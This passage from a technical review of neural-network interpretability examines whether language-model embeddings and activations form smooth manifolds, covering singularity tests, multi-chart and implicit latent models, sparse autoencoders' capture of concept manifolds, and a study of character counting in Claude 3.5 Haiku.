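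Several of Robinson and colleagues' other observations also look like what chance would produce. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but quite different lists of irregular tokens, which they attribute to training, but two random lists would be expected to share only 0.04 tokens. They describe GPT-2's irregular tokens as ones that can only start a word, but they mark just 45 of the 68 that way in their own list. They describe Pythia's as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, though that list includes "psychotic", "reasonable" and "chairman". Their suggestion that irregular tokens have several meanings ("affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb) needs a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, since many ordinary English words also have several meanings.

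### Smooth compared with what?

Even a tiny p-value does not show what kind of irregularity the test has found. A vocabulary is a finite set of points, and a smooth curve can be drawn through any finite set, so the manifold hypothesis is testable only with a limit on how sharply the manifold may bend. Robinson and colleagues set this limit using the reach, and they accept that a rejection can mean either a singularity or a smooth region with high curvature.

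On a circle of radius 1, whose reach is also 1, the slope rises only from 1 to 1.10 as the ball's radius grows to 1, so a test confined to radii below the reach would find little evidence against smoothness. On the hairpin from earlier, with arms 2.5 apart, the slope jumps once the ball touches the other arm. The hairpin is smooth, but at that scale the test can't distinguish it from two pieces that meet. For the GPT-2 symbols above, the informative radii are between about 3.6 and 4.0. A change at 3.9 counts against smoothness only if we assume the reach is larger than 3.9.

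Uneven density can also change the slope, even on a smooth manifold. If points lie along a straight line and are ten times as dense within a distance of 1 from some token as beyond it, the slope drops from 1 to 0.1 at that radius. If the density is ten times higher outside, the slope jumps from 1 to 10, which would count as evidence against even a fibre bundle. The theorem allows for density that varies smoothly, but it applies at small radii, and embeddings cluster by meaning and by how often tokens occur. A useful control would be to run the whole procedure on artificial points from a known smooth manifold, with similar clusters and a similar dimension and number of points. This would also show whether the p-values are accurate, which is uncertain because every token inside one ball is also inside all the larger ones.

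A low-dimensional picture can't establish that a latent space has a cusp, because projection can create cusps. For example, the curve (t, t², t³) is smooth everywhere, but dropping its first coordinate leaves (t², t³), which has a cusp at t = 0. Robinson and colleagues show the neighbourhood of "ember" in Mistral, reduced from 4,096 dimensions to 3, and label it a possible cusp. Its p-value narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold.

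### Pieces of different dimension

The dimensions themselves may be better evidence. In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) estimated a dimension at every token in three of these models. They concluded that the embeddings form a stratified space, in which manifolds of different dimensions, called strata, are joined together like the hair and the sheet.

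The table gives the median dimension for tokens that contain a digit and for those that don't.

| Model | Dimensions of the embedding | Without digits | With digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 498 | 15.8 |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The gap in GPT-2 is very large and is based on 1,694 tokens that contain digits, so sampling error can't explain it. Llemma and Mistral have only 44 and 31 such tokens, nearly half of them isolated from all others. A later poster by Robinson and colleagues shows separate peaks in GPT-2's distribution of dimensions. Numerals, months, weekdays and compass directions make up the peak with the fewest dimensions, single English words make up the next, and word fragments dominate the highest. Weekdays and months form neat rings inside these models, so it makes sense that they would have few dimensions here as well.

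The contrast is more reliable than the exact numbers. In the 2024 paper, Robinson and colleagues fitted each slope over a middle band of radii, and they note that the right band is sensitive to the curves. An early version of the 2025 paper gives GPT-2 a dimension of 389 at small radii and 14 at large ones. For Llemma, whose space has 4,096 dimensions, it gives more than a million at small radii. Slopes like that arise when many tokens are almost the same distance from a given token. If the number of tokens within the radius rises from 10 to 1,000 while the radius grows by 1%, the slope is about 460, whatever the dimension is.

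The 2024 paper also estimates curvature from how much the log-log curve bends. The estimates are strongly negative, with medians of −63 for GPT-2's tokens without digits and −5,036 for Mistral's. These two figures can't be compared directly, because multiplying every embedding by 10 divides the curvature by 100. Uneven density also bends the curve, so the true curvature may not be negative.

Distances can still be measured in a stratified space. The shortest path from the hair to the sheet runs down to the root and then across, so the path from a point 1 unit up the hair to a point on the sheet 5 units from the root has length 6. A neighbour graph with enough points can be used to find this path without any information about dimension. Methods that estimate a tangent or fit a single metric with a fixed number of coordinates will fail near the root. Isolated tokens are a harder case because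 no path within the data reaches them, so the geodesic distance from an isolated token to any other is infinite, as noted in an early version of the 2025 paper.

### From the input table to deeper layers

Most methods in the preceding sections work on activations in a model's middle or late layers, not on token embeddings. Robinson and colleagues give two arguments that irregularities in the embedding table matter in later layers.

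A prompt of w tokens is a point in a space made of w copies of the token space. Robinson and colleagues argue that these product spaces can't all be manifolds if the token space isn't one. For example, if the token space has pieces of dimension 1 and 2, two-token prompts form pieces of dimension 2, 3 and 4. The argument uses a lemma that if the product of a manifold and another space is a manifold, the other space must be one too. This is false in general. R. H. Bing published a counterexample in 1959, the "dogbone space", which is not a manifold even though its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Such examples are unusual, and the argument still works for simple changes of dimension.

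The second argument is a theorem about outputs. Suppose the token space fits inside a smooth manifold of dimension d, the embeddings have ℓ numbers, and someone collects m tokens of response to a prompt of w tokens. If

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w,

then a generic transformer carries the space of prompts into its outputs without merging or tearing any of it, singularities included. With Mistral's small-radius dimension of 48 and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 24 tokens of response are enough. GPT-2 can't meet the condition with its dimension of 389, because 2 × 389 is larger than 768.

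"Generic" means that exceptions are rare among all possible transformers. Training doesn't pick transformers at random, so the theorem can't guarantee anything about a particular one. It also doesn't specify how much a response changes. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with irregular tokens will give less stable responses, but they left the experiments to future work in an early version of their paper. One test would be to replace irregular tokens and matched ordinary tokens with synonyms and compare how much the output distribution changes.

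The 2024 paper goes further and argues that transformer blocks must preserve the dimensions of the token space because they are continuous. Continuity doesn't guarantee this, since the collapsing decoder above is continuous and still flattens half a plane onto a line. A layer could also remove an irregularity in the table or create a new one, as the smooth map (z², z³) does.

Deeper layers also have far more points. Mistral's embedding table has 32,016 vectors, but two-token prompts alone can produce about a billion different activations at the second token. Some quantities, such as the mean of a list of numbers, vary nearly continuously in deeper layers, while the weekdays seem to stay in seven clusters. Both patterns could easily occur in the same layer, with different local dimensions.

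The neighbour-counting method works on any set of points, so researchers could apply it to hidden activations from ordinary text. They would have to avoid templated prompts, because these form clusters and the slope would change at the clusters' edges. Running the test on each layer of a model would show whether the pieces of different dimension in the input table persist, merge or multiply on the way to the output. The researchers would use artificial smooth data as a control and correct for the number of tests.

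## Where one coordinate system is not enough

A space can be smooth everywhere and still have no single coordinate system that covers it. Every short stretch of the weekday circle has a good chart, and no single chart covers the whole circle only because it closes on itself. This differs from the hair in the previous section, which has no chart at all at its root.

Cutting the circle of days between Sunday and Monday and straightening it gives a line, with the days numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Six of the seven neighbouring pairs are still one step apart, but Sunday and Monday are now six steps apart, and their average is 3, which is Thursday. A Riemannian metric on the line can give every small step the right length, but it can't join the two ends, so the shortest route from Sunday to Monday still runs backwards through the whole week.

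### Codes that two points must share

An autoencoder whose latent space is a line has the same problem. Suppose its encoder g continuously maps each point of the circle to a number. Let D(θ) = g(θ) − g(θ + 180°) be the difference between the codes of two opposite points. Going half a turn around the circle swaps the two points and reverses the sign of D. Since D is continuous, it is zero somewhere along the way, so two opposite points have the same code.

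When the encoder gives two opposite points on a circle the same code, the decoder gives them the same output. If the circle has radius 1, the points are 2 apart, so the output is at least 1 away from one of them. An autoencoder that always output the centre would have a worst-case error no larger than this. The average error can still be low after training, though. If the encoder runs back through all its codes within 1% of the circle, only about 1% of the data are reconstructed badly.

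If the decoder covers the interval from 0 to 6, it leaves a gap between Sunday and Monday. If it covers 0 to 7, it overlaps itself, because both ends decode to Monday. Stopping just short of 7 avoids both problems, but then the encoder has to cut the circle, so nearly identical points on either side of the cut get codes at opposite ends of the interval.

All this applies only to a continuous loop. Seven separate clusters fit on a line with no reconstruction error, and only the distances between them are wrong. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekdays are separate states, a low reconstruction error on weekdays does not show whether the model's coordinates form a closed loop.

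Closed surfaces have the same problem. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from a sphere to a plane gives some pair of opposite points the same code. A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, doesn't fit in a plane either. Pairs of cyclic quantities, such as the day of the week and the time of year, naturally form a torus. Two cuts open it into a rectangle whose four corners are all the same point on the torus. If every chart is a disc, a sphere needs at least two charts and a torus at least three.

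### Extra dimensions and shapes chosen in advance

The simplest remedy is to give the latent space more dimensions than the shape has. A circle fits in a plane, and a sphere or a torus fits in three dimensions. Any smooth manifold of intrinsic dimension m fits in 2m dimensions, so at most m extra dimensions are needed. But most of the latent space then lies off the shape, and the straight line between two codes can leave it, as the chord from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle. The researcher therefore still needs a metric or a density estimate to keep paths on the data.

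Another option is to choose the shape in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues used a closed spline for weekdays and an open one for ages because they already knew that days repeat and ages don't. Some VAEs similarly restrict their codes to a sphere. This works for familiar concepts, but a wrong guess can make unrelated points look like neighbours or separate real neighbours, and the shape of an unfamiliar concept is often what the researcher wants to find out.

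### Several charts and the links between them

A researcher can also use several flat latent spaces. On the weekday circle, chart A could cover Monday to Saturday with coordinates u from 0 to 5, and chart B could cover Friday to Tuesday with coordinates v from 0 to 4. The charts overlap between Friday and Saturday, where v = u − 4, and between Monday and Tuesday, where v = u + 3.

The route from Sunday to Wednesday starts in chart B at v = 2 and moves to Monday at v = 3. Monday is u = 0 in chart A, where the route continues to Wednesday at u = 2. This takes three steps, compared with four on the cut line. The two conversion rules differ by 7, the length of the loop. If they were the same, chart B would just continue chart A and one line would be enough, so the information that the week is a circle is entirely in the overlaps.

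*Atlas Generative Models and Geodesic Interpolation* (Stolberg-Larsen and Sommer, 2021) defines a class of generative models that use several charts, each with its own encoder and decoder. A further network gives every data point a weight for each chart, and these weights sum to 1. The class includes some VAEs that researchers had designed to sort data into categories, without considering geometry. It also includes the chart autoencoder of Schonsheck, Chen and Lai. For each data point, this model's loss counts only the reconstruction error of the chart that reconstructs the point best, while another network learns to predict which chart that will be.

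None of these models has explicit conversion rules. Stolberg-Larsen and Sommer get them from data points that belong to two charts at once, and find paths as follows:

1. Train the model, then sample N data points.
2. For each chart, take the points whose weight for that chart exceeds a threshold ε, and encode them there. If ε is below 1/m, every point belongs to at least one chart, because m weights that sum to 1 can't all be smaller than 1/m.
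3. Within each chart, build a neighbour graph with edge lengths measured through the decoder, as in the graph search of Chen, Ferroni and colleagues.
4. Wherever a data point has codes in two charts, join the two codes. The length of this edge is the distance between their decoded outputs, which would be zero if the two charts agreed perfectly.
5. Add the two endpoints to the graph and search for the shortest route with A*.

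They tested this on MNIST digits and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using 2,000 points and 20 neighbours. The single-chart model had eight latent dimensions and the others had seven, with about the same total number of parameters. The last two columns below show the number of extra codes from points in more than one chart, calculated as the number of codes in each graph minus 2,000.

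| Charts | Error, digits | Error, clothing | Extra codes, digits | Extra codes, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0142 | 0.0144 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0134 | 0.0133 | 20 | 69 |
| 4 | 0.0129 | 0.0141 | 175 | 576 |
| 8 | 0.0126 | 0.0148 | 546 | 677 |
| 16 | 0.0129 | 0.0162 | 887 | 1,922 |

Adding charts lowered the reconstruction error on digits, but on clothing the models with 8 and 16 charts had a higher error than the model with one. Multi-chart paths between 100 random pairs of images looked about as good as single-chart paths but tended to be slightly longer. Stolberg-Larsen and Sommer suspect bottlenecks where the charts overlap. The extra codes support this, because with two charts only 20 of the 2,000 digits connect one half of the data to the other, and every path that changes charts has to pass through one of them.

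The experiment shows that paths can cross between charts without obvious damage. It doesn't test the case that motivates the method, because nobody knows whether handwritten digits form a shape that needs more than one chart. The closed loop of pendulum images from earlier would be a better test, because a model with a one-dimensional latent space must fail on it with one chart but could succeed with two.

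### A surface without coordinates

Coordinates aren't strictly necessary for finding a path. It's enough to know which latent points lie on the surface. Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, train a network Π that moves any latent point to the nearest point on the surface. The surface is then the set of points that Π leaves where they are, or in symbols

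z − Π(z) = 0.

A circle, a sphere and a torus are all equally easy to describe this way, because nothing has to be cut open.

They train Π to recover the codes of real data after adding random noise of size σ to them. The best possible network returns a weighted average of the codes near its input, with closer codes counting more. On a flat surface, this average is exactly the nearest point. On a curved surface, it falls slightly inside, by an amount proportional to σ². For a circle of radius 1 and σ = 0.1, the best network sends a point on the circle to radius 0.995.

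The choice of σ matters more when the data have gaps. With σ = 0.1, the seven weekdays, which are 0.87 apart, would remain seven separate points, because Π would send nearly every point to the closest day. A σ of 0.4 would nearly join them into a ring but would also pull the ring inwards by about 8%. Because of symmetry, Π also leaves the exact centre of the circle where it is, so the centre wrongly passes the test for being on the surface.

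The path search uses a chain of latent points with fixed ends, like the searches described earlier, but it adds a penalty for every point that Π would move. The program minimises the chain's energy, increases the penalty and repeats. It can measure each step in the latent space or by the change in the decoded output.

Hartwig and colleagues applied this to human poses, motion-capture recordings and pictures of a toy cow from all angles. Straight latent lines between motion-capture poses gave bodies with contracted shoulders and limbs that passed through each other, while the new paths looked realistic. No single chart can cover the full set of cow pictures, which vary by rotation. A rotation has three degrees of freedom, but the space of all rotations needs at least five dimensions to fit without crossing itself. The trained encoder used six of its sixteen dimensions.

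The comparisons are mostly pictures of decoded paths, and the largest latent space had 84 dimensions, far fewer than Llama's 4,096. The method can show that a point lies on the surface, but it lacks what interpretability usually needs, such as a coordinate that represents "Wednesday". Researchers therefore need another way to work out what a position means.

### One activation, many shapes

All these remedies assume that the data form one shape of low dimension. An activation in a large language model probably represents many things at once, such as the day, the tone of the text, the position in the sentence and the language. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe this with a simple model. Each concept has its own small manifold, and an activation is a sum

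x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ,

with one point from each of the few manifolds that are relevant to the input. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum. If each manifold is a single direction, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to reason with and don't claim that networks satisfy it. They also admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

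A chart with a few coordinates could not cover all of such a sum, partly because the dimensions add up quickly. A weekday circle and a month circle in separate planes give a two-dimensional torus, a third circle gives a three-dimensional shape, and twenty concepts with one coordinate each give a twenty-dimensional shape. By the earlier estimate, even ten dimensions would require hundreds of billions of examples. The relevant concepts also change from one input to the next. If a model has 1,000 of these manifolds and uses 20 at a time, there are about 10⁴¹ possible combinations, each with its own shape.

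When an activation encodes many concepts at once, the distance between two whole activations depends little on any one of them. Suppose the activation contains the weekday circle and twenty other circles, all of radius 1 and in separate planes. The activations for two prompts about the same day that are otherwise unrelated are typically √40, or 6.32, apart. If the prompts are instead about days three apart, the distance rises only to 6.62.

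The weekday ring appears when researchers average activations over many prompts about each day. Every other concept then contributes its average, which is the same for each day if the prompts are balanced, so the averaged activations form the weekday circle shifted by a constant. The ring therefore describes only one component of an activation, and individual activations can lie far from it. In the sum model, steering from Monday to Thursday means adding the difference between the two days' points and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Replacing the whole activation with Thursday's average also erases everything else the prompt contributed.

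Vision models offer some evidence for sums. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studies DINO, an image model that learns without labels, and proposes that its activations form a sum of convex polytopes, which are solid shapes with flat faces. The argument starts from the network's design, in which each attention head (a unit that gathers information from other parts of the image) outputs a weighted average of vectors, and these outputs are added together. An image patch might then be represented as a mixture of a few landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures.

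Unlike the shape in the weekday picture, a polytope is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If animals form a polytope, the midpoint between two animals is a legitimate state and the path has no reason to bend around it. That midpoint would be empty space if animals instead formed a ring or a curved sheet. Each shape could be right for different concepts, which can be tested by checking where activations fall between the landmarks.

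Sums are also a problem for methods that divide activation space into local regions, which are the closest thing to an atlas for a language model. Representing seven days and twelve months separately takes 7 + 12 = 19 landmarks, but covering their combined shape takes 7 × 12 = 84. Adding the 24 hours of the day raises these counts to 43 and 2,016. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if the concepts lie in perpendicular subspaces, landmarks on the combined shape can't lie close to any one concept's manifold, because each landmark also contains a contribution from the others.

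Their measurements fit this argument. A mixture of factor analysers, which gives each region of activation space its own flat coordinates, explained about 55% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. SpaDE, a landmark-based model, explained about 62%, and sparse autoencoders, which add directions together, explained 84% to 96%. Differences in size or training could account for part of the gap, so the evidence is only suggestive.

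### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a language model uses a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the line width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Its input consists only of tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths.

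The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then found ten features (the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder or a similar model) that respond to the character count. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them.

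They also averaged the model's second-layer activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the features. Although the curve is not straight, a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 after the first layer, because the curve advances overall along some direction while twisting in others.

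The model uses this curve. Deleting the subspace that contains it made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and affected them very little otherwise. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions. Their edit does not change the rest of the activation, as an edit should not under the sum model.

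A curve makes the next step of the calculation easy. The model has to compare the count i with the line width k, and an attention head compares two vectors by their inner product. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the inner product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak where the line is nearly full. Suppose instead that each number is an angle on a circle, a·i or a·k. Rotating the count by a·δ gives an inner product of

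cos(a(i + δ − k)),

which is largest when k − i = δ, meaning that δ characters remain. Several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something like this, each with a different offset. Before the rotation, the most similar vectors for counts and widths have a cosine of about 0.25. Afterwards the cosine is close to 1, and the best match is between a count and a slightly larger width.

Packing 150 values into six dimensions can make a distant count look more similar than a closer one. As two counts move apart, the cosine between their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduce these ripples in simulations that confine many points to a few dimensions and pull neighbours together. Distance along the curve avoids the problem because it adds up only the distances between neighbouring counts.

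Curvature isn't needed everywhere, though. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, it did this fairly well, scoring 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Ten features or one coordinate?

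Ten local features or one curved coordinate can describe the representation of the character count, and topology allows either description. The count has a beginning and an end, so it needs only one chart, unlike the weekday, which repeats in a cycle. The ten features resemble the charts of an atlas because neighbouring features overlap, but they come from the method the researchers used to look for them.

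Describing the head's computation with a single coordinate is much shorter than describing it with features. If ten features track the count and another ten track the line width, a description of a head that compares them has to cover up to 100 pairs of features. Described using the curve, the head performs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of the feature description a "complexity tax". The shorter description also helped them predict that there were more heads like this. After finding one head that rotates the curve, they reasoned that a single head couldn't give fine enough resolution at every distance from the line's end, and they found the others.

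But the researchers probably would not have found the curve without the features. They first tried to train probes for the quantities they expected, which went badly because they didn't know to separate the count from the line width, didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks, and started with probes for a single straight direction. Finding the features didn't require these guesses. The researchers still couldn't tell what each feature did from the text that activated it until they tested it on text with known line widths. T-Tech's follow-up, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also finds features that peak at particular positions, and reports that automatic labels often miss what the features do.

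This suggests using features to find a quantity and then a coordinate to explain it. The second step is possible only if researchers can name the quantity and vary it, and a count from 1 to 150 is ideal for this. For something like sarcasm, a list of local features may be the best description available, and a smooth coordinate fitted through them could suggest an order that doesn't exist.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example of what feature labels miss. A curve in a language model's activations runs from words that rhyme with "-ore", such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". Goodfire lists the 23 sparse-autoencoder features that reconstruct the curve, with labels including "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and one about the sides of triangles. Seventeen of the 23 concern words or fragments containing "or", so the post slightly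 overstates the case when it describes them as apparently unrelated. Someone reading the whole list would guess that spelling was involved, though probably not rhyme. In practice, it is hard to know that these 23 features, out of tens of thousands, belong together.

### Do sparse autoencoders capture the shapes?

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways a sparse autoencoder could represent a manifold. In compact capture, the same small group of features is active at every point and spans the subspace that contains the manifold. Two perpendicular directions would be enough for a circle. In shattering, each feature covers its own patch of the manifold and hardly any two are active together, as when each weekday has its own feature. Dilution lies in between, with many overlapping features and no small group that accounts for the whole manifold.

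They prove that good reconstruction implies compact capture if the manifold lies in a subspace that exactly k features span and no two features in the dictionary are too similar. The largest absolute cosine between any two features, μ, must be less than 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k = 2, so μ must be less than 1/3.

The theorem is more optimistic than it looks, because its proof replaces the trained encoder with an ideal one that can use negative amounts of a feature, while the sparse autoencoders in question use only positive amounts. With positive amounts, two features can reach only the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three features. When three directions surround a point in a plane, at least one pair has a cosine of 0.5 or more in size, which is over the limit of 1/3. The autoencoder could shift the circle into a wedge by adding a constant vector, but it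 adds the same vector to every input, including inputs unrelated to weekdays. The design therefore causes some fragmentation even for a circle.

Experiments with artificial data produced all three outcomes. The researchers built 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, and trained autoencoders on sums of them in 128 dimensions. The autoencoders produced shattering when few features were active per input and dilution when many were. Capture was best at about four active features, but even then it must have been incomplete, because each test input was a sum of four manifolds, which together span about ten dimensions on average, too many for four features to capture.

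On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found dilution. They trained five types of autoencoder on activations from layer 19, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features. For each known concept, they picked the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the selected features together reconstructed the manifold. The fit kept improving even when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the manifold spans. For the concept of calendar years, many autoencoders learned features for the decade and features for the last digit, which are active once every ten years. The last-digit features don't cover connected stretches of the curve, so a researcher who expected each feature to act as a local chart would misread them.

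Dilution hides a shape but does not destroy it. Different autoencoders learned quite different features, but their responses to points on one manifold matched closely. Similarly, retraining decoders changed the coordinates but not the distances.

To recover a shape, someone has to work out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features that point in similar directions, which did find the weekday ring. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because features on distant parts of one curve may point in unrelated directions. They look at which features are active together instead. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. They fit the model

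p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j once the model has accounted for all the others. Features that jointly span a manifold have positive links. Features for separate days have strong negative links, since a prompt about Monday is rarely also about Tuesday. Grouping features by the strength of their links, whatever the sign, should therefore find both kinds.

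In a test with three known features each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is. Comparing the features' directions or their ordinary correlations did not separate the groups clearly. However, separating nine features chosen in advance is easier than sorting a whole dictionary. When the researchers sorted one, they recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new curve that seems to track measurement uncertainty in scientific text. These examples are encouraging, but we can't tell from them how many of the other groups were accidental. Running the same procedure on shuffled activity patterns would help estimate how often it finds a convincing curve where there is none.

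In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of this work, Goodfire doubts that grouping features after training is the most efficient approach and says it is developing new architectures to find manifolds directly. A good part of the benefit may not require a smooth curve. When Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama through temperatures, colours and days, they joined the averages for successive ranges of values with straight segments, and the outputs still changed smoothly. They didn't compare this with a fitted curve, but the result suggests that straight segments are a serious alternative to the splines discussed earlier, and they need no chart beyond the order of the averages.
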